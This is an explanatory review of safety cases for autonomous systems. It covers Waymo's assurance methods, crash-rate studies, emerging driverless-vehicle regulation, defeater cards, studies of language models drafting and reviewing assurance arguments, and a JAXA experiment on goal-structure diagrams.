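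NVIDIA, which makes evaluation tools for driverless cars, says developers need to demonstrate a failure rate of around one per 10⁷ to 10⁸ hours on real roads. By the same arithmetic as for the hospital robot, showing a rate of one per 10⁷ hours with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a failure. The Bench2Drive routes total 33 kilometres, or roughly 1.1 hours of driving at 30 kilometres an hour, so a system would have to complete the full set about 27 million times without a failure. SimLingo fails on about 72 of the 220 routes each time. The comparison is rough, because Bench2Drive has far more hazards per kilometre than ordinary driving and counts lesser violations as failures. NVIDIA concludes that developers need to combine road tests, simulation and monitoring of cars in service.

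In reconstructions of real road scenes by You and colleagues, only 41 of SimLingo's 60 runs were free of collisions and departures from the road. This gives some idea of how well its driving transfers. The drop isn't surprising, since SimLingo had learned to drive entirely on CARLA's artificial images, but results from CARLA alone would not reveal this kind of failure.

Splitting the goals by scenario, as Yu and colleagues do, should at least make such failures easier to locate. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) reached a similar view in *When and How Severely* after testing another driving model, Alpamayo R1, on 15,968 combinations of a driving clip and an attack. They argue for a separate safety limit for each scenario because a single aggregate limit can mislead.

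### Who evaluated the case

Yu and colleagues evaluated RAISE by applying it themselves to SimLingo. They report no review by independent safety engineers or by SimLingo's developers, and no comparison with a case built by another method. Their study shows that the patterns can be used to build a goal structure for one system, but not that other engineers would produce a sound one. They published their full hazard analysis, so an outside reviewer could check it.

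The RAISE team describes its method as an initial approach and plans to test it on other driving models, including AutoVLA and EMMA. The team also plans new patterns for ambiguous or malicious instructions, conflicting information from sensors, uncertainty, explanations and ethical decisions. The pattern for ambiguous or malicious instructions is the most urgent for a car that takes instructions. For example, "Make a turn up ahead" is neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. The best response may be to ask the passenger which way to turn, but neither existing pattern covers asking for clarification.

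## Driverless cars in public service: checking whether the claims are supported

SimLingo has only driven in simulation, but Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, carries passengers in several American cities without a human driver. Its safety case has to support decisions about real streets, so someone has to check whether each claim in it has enough support. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a bottom-up method in which reviewers score individual claims and documents before they judge the argument as a whole. Schnelle and colleagues work for Waymo and intend the scores mainly for a company's own decisions about what to improve.

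### Two scores for a claim and one for a document

Reviewers assess whether the company has specified a process for making each claim true (procedural support) and whether it can demonstrate that people applied the process (implementation support). A maintenance manual that nobody follows would provide good procedural support but poor implementation support. The reverse would be true of a skilled crew that looks after the cars but writes nothing down, and its good results might end when the crew changes.

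Reviewers also assess the status of each piece of evidence, such as whether a report is a draft or finished, separately from how well it supports the claims that cite it. A rough draft may already contain the data a claim needs, and finishing a report doesn't guarantee that it will.

Schnelle and colleagues provide detailed scoring tables. The example below is invented and uses a simpler scale, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (complete). For a document, 2 means final and approved, and 1 means a draft. The argument is about cars that stop where they shouldn't:

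- Goal: The new software release adequately controls the risk from badly placed stops.
  - Goal A: Across four cities, the cars make no more than 2 such stops per 10,000 miles.
    - Solution: Report of stops in test drives.
  - Goal B: Staff reach a stranded car within 20 minutes.
    - Solution: Log of recovery drills.

| Claim | Procedural support | Implementation support | Status of the evidence |
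|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2: a procedure defines a badly placed stop and how to count it | 1: the team counted stops in only three of the four cities | 2: final report |
| B | 2: a plan assigns staff and sets the time limit | 2: drills in all four cities met the limit | 1: draft log |

If the reviewers added the three scores together, A and B would both get 5 out of 6, even though B needs only a signature and A needs test drives in another city. Keeping the scores separate lets the team see what work remains.

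The gap under A also weakens the goal above it. Suppose the three cities each had 1 badly placed stop per 10,000 miles and the fourth, with the same mileage, turns out to have 6. The overall rate is then (1 + 1 + 1 + 6) / 4 = 2.25, which is over the limit. Averaging the four claim scores would give the parent goal 7 out of 8 and make the gap look minor. A more cautious rule for this example gives the parent the lowest score beneath it, which is 1.

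Even that rule can't reveal a missing goal, such as keeping the car from braking so suddenly that the vehicle behind hits it. Schnelle and colleagues assess the support for claims individually and in aggregate, but they call the result "not conclusive on its own" and a starting point for Waymo's wider Case Credibility Assessment. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), that assessment also examines from the top down whether the arguments are suitable and reasonable.

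### What people outside Waymo can check

Outsiders can read the method but can't repeat the scoring, because they can't see the full set of claims, the evidence for them or the scores. A Waymo spokesperson said in a 2023 email quoted by The Verge Today that companies typically share actual safety cases with regulators because the cases often contain sensitive business information.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of how Waymo decides whether a release is ready. It lists twelve criteria, including cybersecurity, compliance with traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and predicted collision rates. For one criterion, Waymo tests how well the car avoids collisions that other road users initiate, and compares the result with that of a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the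 conflict. Waymo's staff weigh the criteria together because they know of no way to combine such different risks into one number.

Favarò and colleagues publish no targets. They argue that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after a more precise discussion of what to measure. This is a fair point about an industry standard, but without published targets, readers who find a criterion sensible still can't judge whether any release met it.

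Waymo approves each release under a "Safety Framework" of principles, methods and governance. The safety case is meant to show that applying this framework consistently will keep the risk from each release acceptable. So the case is largely about the approval process. If the case is sound, Waymo doesn't need a new argument for every software update, but a flaw in the process could affect every release.

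One of the twelve criteria, "impeded progress", covers improper stops, strandings and unnecessary slowing. Waymo sets targets for events such as stops near fast roads, delays to other vehicles and trips that the car can't complete, and compares the predicted rates with them. Its safety criteria therefore include a progress goal, because a car stranded in a traffic lane endangers and delays other people. This goal is narrower than one about serving passengers, because a fleet parked in its depot would meet it.

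In November 2025 Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed the policies for creating claims, identifying evidence and managing the case, and interviewed staff to check that they applied these policies. They confirmed that the programme followed ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases, and an industry guide to assessing safety cases. The guide appears to be SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Assessment of Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicles* (2025), which came out a month earlier and is meant to help reviewers identify gaps and evaluate uncertainties.

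The audit is useful evidence that Waymo has a process for managing its safety case and follows it. It is much weaker evidence that the cars are safe, because a company could manage a safety case perfectly even if one of its claims was false. Waymo's announcement also includes no finding on whether a particular release met its targets.

### Four arguments that leave out a subgoal

In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, Kane, Black and Koopman (2019) collected mistakes they had seen in numerous safety cases, mostly for autonomous ground vehicles. The approaches they examine include compliance with a standard written for other systems, test mileage, simulation and formal verification. Each can supply good evidence, but an argument that relies on only one of them leaves out at least one specific subgoal, which a reviewer can check for.

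Conventional car standards rate a fault partly by how well the driver can control the car despite it. If the headlights fail, for example, a driver can slow down and pull over. A certificate that assumes a driver will respond is weaker evidence of safety for a driverless car. Koopman, Kane and Black say in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* that a safety case should treat defects already reported on comparable production vehicles as credible, including uncommanded acceleration, slow brakes and a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the car's true direction. A safety case that relies on such a certificate also needs to show, as a subgoal, that the driving system copes with every vehicle fault the standard left to the human driver.

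Standards bodies and developers have since largely accepted this point. UL 4600, the 2020 American standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case. Waymo's hazard analysis covers the base vehicle as well as the sensors and software.

**Miles driven.** Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, and related posts, calculate how much driving it would take to support a claim about deaths. American roads had 1.18 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2016, or one per 85 million miles. Let M be the average distance between deaths that the developer wants to demonstrate, and r the number of deaths during testing. For 95% confidence, the miles required are

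M × χ²(0.95, 2r + 2) / 2,

where χ² is a value from a standard statistical table. With M at 85 million, the answer is 255 million miles if nobody dies, 403 million after one death and 535 million after two.

The formula applies only if the developer tests one unchanged system in conditions like those it will meet in service. But developers fix problems as they find them, and Koopman and colleagues would generally not count miles driven before the last change that could affect safety. A fix can introduce a new fault, and may also improve safety very little. If the software has 100,000 rare faults, each of which causes a crash once in 10 billion miles, together they cause a crash every 100,000 miles. Fixing 100 of them lowers the crash rate by only 0.1%.

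The cars in a fleet also share software faults. If Halloween costumes confuse the software, they may confuse every car on the same evening, before anyone can write a fix. A safety argument based on mileage therefore needs a subgoal that the miles are representative of the current release and its operating domain, including rare events that affect many cars at once.

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, more than the 255 million required if there are no deaths. This doesn't establish the claim about deaths, because Waymo drove those miles with a succession of releases, and a single death in any crash would raise the requirement to 403 million. Waymo's criteria address the missing subgoal by requiring it to compare each release's predicted collisions with those of earlier releases, and to have confidence in the prediction for the particular places and fleet size. The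 results of those comparisons are not public.

**Simulation.** A developer can simulate a child running into the road thousands of times without endangering anyone, but even a perfect simulator tests only the events that somebody thought to include. Records of human crashes suggest some of these events, but they contain few examples of the situations that people handle easily and software may not. As with Hodge and colleagues' robot, passing the same scenarios after a fix shows little about new ones. The argument needs evidence that the simulator is accurate, and it also needs the subgoal that the scenarios include the rare events that matter on the road.

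Waymo's criterion for severe crashes is close to this subgoal. It calls for assessing how well the tests cover foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury, and estimating how many such situations remain unknown, based for example on how often new ones turn up. A falling rate of discovery is encouraging if the team keeps searching in new places, but the rate will also fall if the team keeps driving the same streets in the same weather.

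**Proof alone.** Koopman and colleagues say that formal methods could help with rare events, but ask whether the assumptions behind a proof are themselves vulnerable to them. Consider an invented proof that a car always keeps a safe distance from the one in front. Both travel at speed v. The following car reacts after t seconds and brakes at rate a, and the proof assumes that the leading car brakes no harder than b. The gap must be at least

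vt + v²/2a − v²/2b.

At 25 metres per second, with t = 0.5, a = 6 and b = 8, this is about 25.5 metres. If the leading car hits an overturned lorry and stops within 2 metres, the following car would need a gap of about 63 metres, so it crashes even though the proof is correct. The missing subgoal is that the proof's assumptions hold throughout the operating domain, or that the car detects in time when they don't.

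The rover team met the same problem with a planner that avoided only known obstacles. No general answer has appeared for road vehicles. Favarò and colleagues say that no single method can cover every risk with adequate confidence. That is a reason to combine proof with tests, but it doesn't help an engineer identify which assumptions will fail.

The practice published in 2025 has goals where Kane and colleagues found gaps, at least for the first three faults. Only Waymo and the regulators who see its case can assess whether the evidence under those goals is sufficient.

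### What the crash rates support

Cars in service can supply evidence that no test before deployment could. The newest comparison is IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund. It supports a specific claim:

- Goal: Between 2021 and 2024, in four cities, driverless Waymo cars were in fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers.

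Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles without a driver. The comparison group was everyone who drove in the same places over the same period, and they covered about 222 billion miles.

| Crashes compared | Waymo's rate per mile against that of human drivers |
|---|---|
| All four cities | 68% lower |
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher (small sample) |
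| Crashes with injuries | 81% lower |
| Crashes involving a single vehicle | 85% lower |

Driverless-car companies had to report scrapes that few people would mention to the police, which made a fair comparison difficult. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads in which the automation was engaged. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

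The result depends on those judgements, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse it. Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles is 1.28 per million, which implies a human rate of about 4 per million. If the researchers had wrongly discarded another 64 driverless Waymo crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 36% lower than the human rate. Chance is a smaller concern, since with 64 crashes the 95% range runs from roughly 59% to 75% lower, if the human rate is treated as exact. People also fail to report around half of all crashes, so the official human rate is too low, which biases the comparison against Waymo.

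The study gives much less support to other claims. It can't show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths, because it covers only 50 million miles, and American drivers on average travel farther than that for each death they cause. The human group included drunk and drowsy drivers, so doing better than its average is easier than matching a careful and competent driver. The large differences between cities also make it risky to apply the overall figure to a new city.

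The data also stop at the end of 2024. By June 2026 Waymo had driven more than five times as far, with newer software. Anyone using the study in an argument about today's cars would need to add the goal that the current release is at least as safe as those in the study, and support it with evidence.

Waymo has published a similar study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles and breaks the crashes into eleven types. The IIHS researchers are independent of Waymo, but they also relied on mileage that the company provides voluntarily. Other companies don't provide theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. IIHS concludes that the present reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

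### Where the law requires a safety case

The clearest legal requirement is in a new United Nations regulation on fully driverless systems. The UN forum that writes international vehicle rules adopted it on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes it as built around a safety case and a safety management system. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as Regulation No. 185, and it applies to cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers. A manufacturer will need to meet it to get UN type approval, which is an authority's approval of a vehicle design before sale.

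The forum also considered a matching Global Technical Regulation, meant for countries outside the type-approval system. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposal requires a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire driving task. Manufacturers must also test virtually, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring the vehicles afterwards. GlobalAutoRegs records that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that both drafts rely on these elements more than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The quality of the assessor is therefore important, because two authorities should reach the same verdict on a fixed braking test but could easily disagree about whether a safety case has enough evidence.

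Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. Under the 1958 agreement behind it, countries have six months after formal notification to object. But before the vote, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) noted that international rules already required a "safety argumentation" for type approval of automated vehicles.

Britain is a party to the 1958 agreement and also has its own law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. Ministers must publish safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves much of the application procedure to regulations. The 2022 report that led to the Act, by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, recommended that applicants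 submit a safety case. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, and companies were still waiting for the full authorisation scheme in December 2026.

The United States has no federal requirement for a safety case. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and lights. A company can fit a driving system to an ordinary car that meets these standards without federal approval of how the system drives.

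In January 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed a voluntary scheme for overseeing driverless vehicles (*ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, 2025). According to PolicyRisk's summary, companies that joined would have had to provide an independent assessment of their safety case. The law firm Sidley reports that NHTSA has since published a notice withdrawing the proposal.

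A vehicle that doesn't meet the standards, such as one with no brake pedal, needs an exemption. NHTSA may grant one if the application meets one of four legal grounds and the exemption is consistent with the public interest and federal safety law. A company could submit a safety case with its application, but the law requires specified information and findings rather than a structured argument.

The federal proposals of 2026 would mostly reduce the need for exemptions. In March, NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) proposed changes to the standard on gear controls. *US regulator proposes ending manual brake rules for driverless vehicles* (Vimal, 2026) reports that in June the agency proposed dropping the requirement for hand and foot brake controls in vehicles that only a computer can drive. These changes make sense for a car with no driver's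 seat. But if they become final, some vehicles will no longer need an exemption, and NHTSA will lose an occasion to ask why the company thinks they are safe.

Several bills pending in Congress at the end of June might create a federal framework (Inside Global Tech, 2026). For now, federal oversight of how these cars drive depends heavily on crash reports and recalls, which come after something has gone wrong.

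## Finding gaps in an argument, and using language models to write and review it

Waymo's reviewers score how much support each claim has. A reviewer can also try to break the argument. Take one line of the hospital robot's case, the goal that the robot strikes people no more than once in 10,000 encounters, with a report of 30,000 clean stopping tests beneath it. There are three places to attack:

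- **The claim.** Another hospital's log shows 8 strikes in 20,000 encounters with the same robot. That is four times the limit, so the goal is probably false whatever the tests found.
- **The evidence.** The technicians restarted any test in which the robot reacted late, and left those runs out of the report.
- **The step between them.** The report is accurate, but every test used a standing adult, and many people in the corridor use wheelchairs.

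A rebutting defeater casts doubt on the claim itself, while an undercutting defeater removes a reason to believe the claim, which may still be true. The type of defeater affects what needs fixing. More tests could answer the doubt about wheelchairs, but the log of strikes probably means that somebody has to change the robot.

Reviewers usually have work to do before they get this far. Yu and Sivakumar's team, in Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, take four review criteria from the GSN standard, in order of increasing difficulty:

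1. Argument comprehension: find the claims and trace each one to its evidence.
2. Well-formedness: look for loops, unsupported claims and evidence with no clear role.
3. Expressive sufficiency: check that a reader can understand every element, with the help of the documents it refers to.
4. Criticism and defeat: decide whether the premises are enough for the conclusion, and look for defeaters.

The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 documents. Reviewers who have to reconstruct an argument of that size may comment on its presentation instead of its reasoning.

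### Recording a doubt on a defeater card

A reviewer's doubt is of little use to a later engineer who can't tell where it came from or whether anyone answered it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording these doubts, called defeaters. Its 16 documentation criteria, derived from 46 papers, include the source of the doubt, the assumptions behind it and the risk that remains after a fix. The form's header gives the defeater's type (for example logical, evidence-based or contextual) and status (open, mitigated or residual).

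One of their two worked cards concerns a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight. To avoid other aircraft, it combines a camera, radar and the position signals that aircraft broadcast. With the wording shortened, the card looks like this:

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Header | Type: evidence validity. Version 1.0, March 2025. Status: open. |
| What? | Claim: the system reliably identifies and classifies all nearby airborne hazards. Doubt: when the sensors disagree, it alternates between "avoid" and "ignore". |
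| Why? | The argument assumes that several sensors make detection more reliable, but badly calibrated sensors can reinforce each other's errors. The drone took evasive action late in 2 of 8 test flights. |
| Who? | Specialists in safety assurance, machine perception and flight regulation. |
| When? | In glare near the horizon or partial cloud; in 15% of 100 test missions. |
| Where? | The software that combines the sensors, on daytime flights in mixed visibility. |
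| How? | Stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun. Some airframes can't do this, and the drone may still miss aircraft. |

The doubt is rightly marked "open". Limiting the camera's angle helps with glare, but the doubt's full description also mentions radar clutter and partly hidden objects. A camera that never points towards the sun may also miss an aircraft coming from that direction. As evidence for the fix, the team cites consistent results over 50 flights and strong agreement with human labels, but doesn't report how many aircraft the system missed before and after the change.

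To close the card, the team would need that count, an answer for radar clutter, and a rule for airframes without the fix, such as a ban on flights when the sun is low. The team would also have to reword the claim, because a system that may still miss some aircraft doesn't identify "all" of them.

The detail on the card also lets a reader catch mistakes. According to the card, delays of more than 1.5 seconds broke a 2-second limit, but a 1.6-second delay is within that limit. The card also attaches the doubt to claim C3.2, while the paper's text attaches it to G1.2. If the reviewer had written only "sensor fusion may be unreliable", nobody could have noticed the problem with the delays.

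The other card, about a circuit made of DNA, has the status "mitigated", which here means that the team has an answer with known limits. After the researchers adjusted the molecules, the circuit's timing stayed within 5% of the prediction, but they still list temperature and ageing chemicals as risks.

Gohar and colleagues have published twelve more cards but haven't yet studied how other engineers use them. They found that several defeaters in the literature amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". The questions on the card should discourage defeaters like these, but they can't stop a team from recording many trivial doubts and leaving out the serious ones, which Gohar and colleagues call defeater hacking.

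### Language models that fill in patterns

Denney and Pai's algorithm needs its facts in a table, but researchers hope that language models can fill in patterns from ordinary documents. Odu's team at York University in Toronto ran an early experiment in 2024. They rewrote patterns as logical rules and asked two models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, to produce cases that followed them. For the hospital's pattern, a rule might be

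∀h (hazard(h) → supports(goal(h), top goal)),

which requires a goal for every hazard on the list.

The team compared the results with human-written cases using exact matches, BLEU (which counts shared runs of words) and cosine similarity (which compares numerical representations of two texts). These measures reward similar wording, but sentences with similar wording can contradict each other. For example, "The robot never enters the road" and "The robot often enters the road" differ by only one word.

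Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, analysed 185 machine-written cases from this work, along with human-written cases for five products:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity of the text | 0.105 |
| Share of human-written elements with a machine-written match | 0.753 |
| Share of machine-written links also in the human case | 0.489 |
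| Share of human-written links also in the machine case | 0.529 |

Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude from the score of 0.753 that the model largely recovered the human content. Their formula doesn't support this, because it pairs as many elements as possible and sets no minimum similarity. The human cases averaged 24.2 elements and the machine cases 17.1, so random pairing would match about 71% of the human elements. The link scores are more informative, but they partly measure GPT-4o's work, because the original data had no links between the machine-written elements and Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o add them.

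In a later paper, *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang wrote a safety case by hand and then had a language model recreate it. The case covers the part of Apollo, an open-source driving system, that predicts where other road users will go. They followed three of the six AMLAS stages and left out the ones on data, training and verification. They gave the model the sixteen documents they had produced along the way, so people had already found the hazards and written the requirements.

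It could easily inherit their omissions too. The team looked for malfunctions by combining each of five functions with the single word "wrongly", so the list doesn't include a correct prediction that arrives too late. Odu and colleagues favour combining human expertise with a model, which fits how they divided the work.

In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) describe a newer system that finds its own evidence. They gave a model one requirement at a time from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and let it search a company's files. The product being assessed was a wildfire monitor with a camera that detects smoke. The model wrote 70 assurance cases, and 307 of the 356 pieces of evidence in them (86.2%) cited a source.

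Ikhwantri and colleagues treat the other 49 as signs of missing documentation, but the search may have missed a document, or the model may have invented the evidence. They say that the 86.2% measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct.

They also trained a second model to check whether each piece of evidence supports its claim. It was right 88% of the time on records from an independent auditor, but the test had at most 30 examples, so that is about three or four errors. The training data used links from the generated cases as examples of good support. For bad examples, it paired an element with one it didn't directly support, such as an unrelated claim. A model can learn to judge whether evidence is relevant from these examples, but not whether there is enough of it. The hospital's first report, on 500 stopping tests, is plainly relevant to the risk of striking people, so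 such a checker might accept it even though the limit called for about 30,000 tests.

### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues had four models review four published cases, including those for Apollo and a pump that delivers painkillers. Each model applied the four GSN criteria separately, using three kinds of prompt, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 960 reviews.

The study has no human review as a reference, because none was publicly available. Instead, two co-authors agreed on guidelines, and one of them rated all 960 reviews for how informative, coherent and useful they were. These are the averages, where 1 is best and 5 is worst:

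| Model | Plain instructions | With steps to follow | With steps and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

In its best condition, DeepSeek-R1 explained its objections better than it chose them. It scored about 1.2 for being informative and 1.9 for coherence, but a worse 2.7 for usefulness. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so today's models may well do better.

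The models also graded the cases themselves from 1 to 5. Yu and colleagues measured how far these grades agreed with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The twelve values ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and nine were negative. This kappa counts grades of 2 and 3 as a complete disagreement, so it may exaggerate the differences. Even so, an author who got a good grade from one model would have little reason to expect the same from another. The study doesn't report how well human raters agree with each other.

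The pump's safety case shows some typical errors. Two of its goals have the label G3. One, about giving too much of the drug, is undeveloped, and DeepSeek-R1 correctly pointed this out. The other, about giving too little, has evidence beneath it, but Gemini reported that both lacked support. In other reviews, the models:

- missed some undeveloped goals and duplicated labels
- referred to elements that weren't in the case
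- objected to supporting documents that they hadn't seen
- gave advice too general to act on, especially after plain instructions.

The models did best at checking form, which ordinary software can already do. Finding defeaters needs more judgement. In the Apollo case, DeepSeek-R1's output included the objection that the operational test logs might not support both goals that cite them if the logs didn't cover both design and operation. This objection would be fair for almost any logs. To turn it into a useful defeater, somebody has to read the logs and identify a situation they don't cover. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models can assist human reviewers but not replace them.

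### Telling machine-written cases from human ones

A regulator might want to know whether a language model wrote an assurance case. Ikhwantri and Marijan represented each case as a graph, with the text as nodes and the links as edges, and trained neural networks to distinguish machine-written cases from human-written ones. Their two best networks each classified 70 of 72 test cases correctly (97.2%). They report an F1 score of about 0.94 in their abstract. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are machine-written with the share of machine-written cases found.

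The test set contained 61 machine-written cases and only 11 human ones. A program that always answered "machine" would be right 84.7% of the time, with an F1 of

2 × 0.847 × 1 / (0.847 + 1) ≈ 0.92.

An F1 of 0.94 is therefore barely better than a constant answer, though the two best networks, at 0.984, clearly beat it.

Even the networks may have learned to recognise something other than authorship. Of the 46 human-written cases in the whole collection, 39 come from one drone project and use a tree format organised by requirement, while the machine-written cases use GSN and are organised by product. A network could therefore score well by recognising drone vocabulary or the tree format. A fairer test would use human-written and machine-written cases about the same products in the same notation.

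Ikhwantri and Marijan also trained networks to predict which elements an author would link, which could help a reviewer spot a missing connection. The best network trained only on human-written cases ranked a real link above a false one about 86% of the time. When it was trained only on machine-written cases, the figure was 67%, where guessing would give 50%. As training data, machine-written cases are therefore a poor substitute for the human-written ones that companies keep confidential. Ikhwantri and Marijan point out that neither test assesses the quality of an argument. Whether a human or a machine wrote a case doesn't determine whether it is sound.

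### Should a model save people the effort?

Small companies often have no compliance specialist, and Ikhwantri and colleagues want to spare them much of the work of finding and organising documents. An automatic review could also run after every software update, which is too often for people to review 500 pages. It might be worth having if it caught even a few real gaps between human reviews.

Graydon and Lehman (2025), two NASA researchers, doubt that the savings are real. Their *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* reviewed 14 works and concluded that none had shown these uses to be effective. Six had tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. In one, a model fully matched more than half of the known defeaters in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. But the examples predated the models' training cut-offs,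 so the models may have been repeating what they had read. The examples were also small and academic, and left out much of what real certification requires.

The later studies use other measures, but these also depend mostly on the text. Suppose the hospital's technicians did leave the late reactions out of their test report. The case would still resemble a good reference case, its form would be correct, and its evidence would cite a source, so every score would stay the same even though the robot might be hitting people. A model could find the problem only if somebody gave it the original test records to compare with the report.

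Bloomfield's objection concerns the people who write the case. The talk *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… ..would AI do any better?* (Bloomfield, 2025) distinguishes effort that improves a case from effort that only gets in the way. An engineer who struggles to explain why 30,000 tests are enough may discover that none of them involved a wheelchair, and can then warn whoever decides whether to use the robot. Renumbering the goals afterwards takes effort too, but teaches nobody anything. If a model does both jobs, the company may get the same document, but its engineers may understand the argument less well.

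He isn't against automation, and has used Gemini to translate 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple logical form. It kept the meaning of 249 claims (87%) and altered or lost it in the other 36. In one, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities".

He also asked ChatGPT and Gemini for defeaters to a project's claims, and used the overlap between their lists to estimate how many there were in total. Biologists count fish in the same way, by tagging some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ defeaters and share m, the estimate is

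N = n₁n₂ / m.

In an invented example, two lists of 30 and 24 items share 12, so the estimated total is 60. But models trained on similar text tend to list the same items. If that raised the overlap to 18, the estimate would fall to 40, and the search would look more complete only because the models were alike. Bloomfield's own figures were about 40 found out of an estimated 70, and he calls the method speculative.

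The exercise helped him think, partly because the models made different assumptions about what the case covered. But they missed the defeater he considered most important and found only its general class. He also found the process "somewhat addictive" and warned that it could displace actual thinking. Long lists of doubts are also slow to assess. If an engineer needs half an hour for each of 40 doubts, every review takes 20 hours, and the engineer will be strongly tempted to skim.

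Graydon and Lehman agree that the thinking is the hard part and can't be automated. They add that supervising a model is a different task from writing an argument, and nobody knows how well people supervise models. A checklist of common defeaters might help engineers as much as a model does.

On this evidence, using language models to challenge a case that people have written makes more sense than having the models write it. A tired reviewer may accept a mistaken argument from a model, which is worse than losing some time on a mistaken objection. The risk is that a team stops looking for gaps once the model produces no more objections. Researchers could test how serious this is by planting known gaps in a case and comparing how many of them engineers find with a model, with a checklist and with neither.

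## Studies of how well readers follow goal structures

In *Explication and evaluation of general safety requirements using GSN* (2016), Kakimoto, Kawaguchi and colleagues gave a safety document with planted errors to 20 technical staff of JAXA, Japan's space agency. They counted how many errors the staff corrected with and without a goal structure to guide them.

### The experiment at Japan's space agency

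Computers that control hazards on the International Space Station must meet a set of short, general NASA requirements. One requires the computer to start up in a known, safe state. NASA's reviewers expect the system to be safe while it starts as well as afterwards, but a newcomer might think it only has to be safe once it has finished starting. Engineers who had worked on Japan's space laboratory and cargo craft knew from experience what the reviewers expected.

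Kakimoto and colleagues rewrote the requirements as goal structures. Each requirement's original sentence became a top goal, and interpretations that had passed earlier safety reviews became its subgoals. For example, one subgoal of the start-up requirement is that the system stays safe from power-on to its initial state.

Ten of the staff used the goal structures, and the other ten used only the original text. Each had up to 40 minutes to review an invented hazard report for a cargo craft, in which some of the countermeasures were wrong. The review had four questions, and a reader got a point for finding the error and correcting the countermeasure. The readers then rated how well they had done.

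| Measure | Goal structures | Original text |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Average time | 38.4 minutes | 33.7 minutes |
| Correlation of score with self-rating for finding errors | 0.55 | −0.25 |
| Correlation of score with self-rating for correcting them | 0.66 | 0.15 |

The 26% improvement that Kakimoto and colleagues report is the relative difference between the average scores, (2.4 − 1.9) / 1.9. The absolute difference is half a question, and the readers with goal structures still got 40% of the questions wrong. They also took 14% longer, so their score per hour was only about 11% higher. The true difference in time may be larger, because their average of 38.4 minutes suggests that many reached the 40-minute limit.

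The paper is inconsistent about the size of the effect. The English abstract gives 23% instead of 26%, and one table gives the goal-structure group an average of 2.78, which ten whole-number scores can't produce. Kakimoto and colleagues report a statistically significant difference (p = 0.028), but the subgroup averages in the same table imply a wide spread of scores. With that spread, a gap of half a question between two groups of ten would give a p-value of at least about 0.14. The 26% result is therefore promising but not established.

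Even a larger experiment of this design would not show that diagrams are clearer than text, because the two groups also received different information. The goal structures contained know-how that the original requirements left out. A reader who sees "safe from power-on to initial state" in a box has an advantage over one who has to guess it, and would have the same advantage if the words were in a paragraph. A third group, given the added know-how in prose, would have separated the effect of the information from the effect of the diagram.

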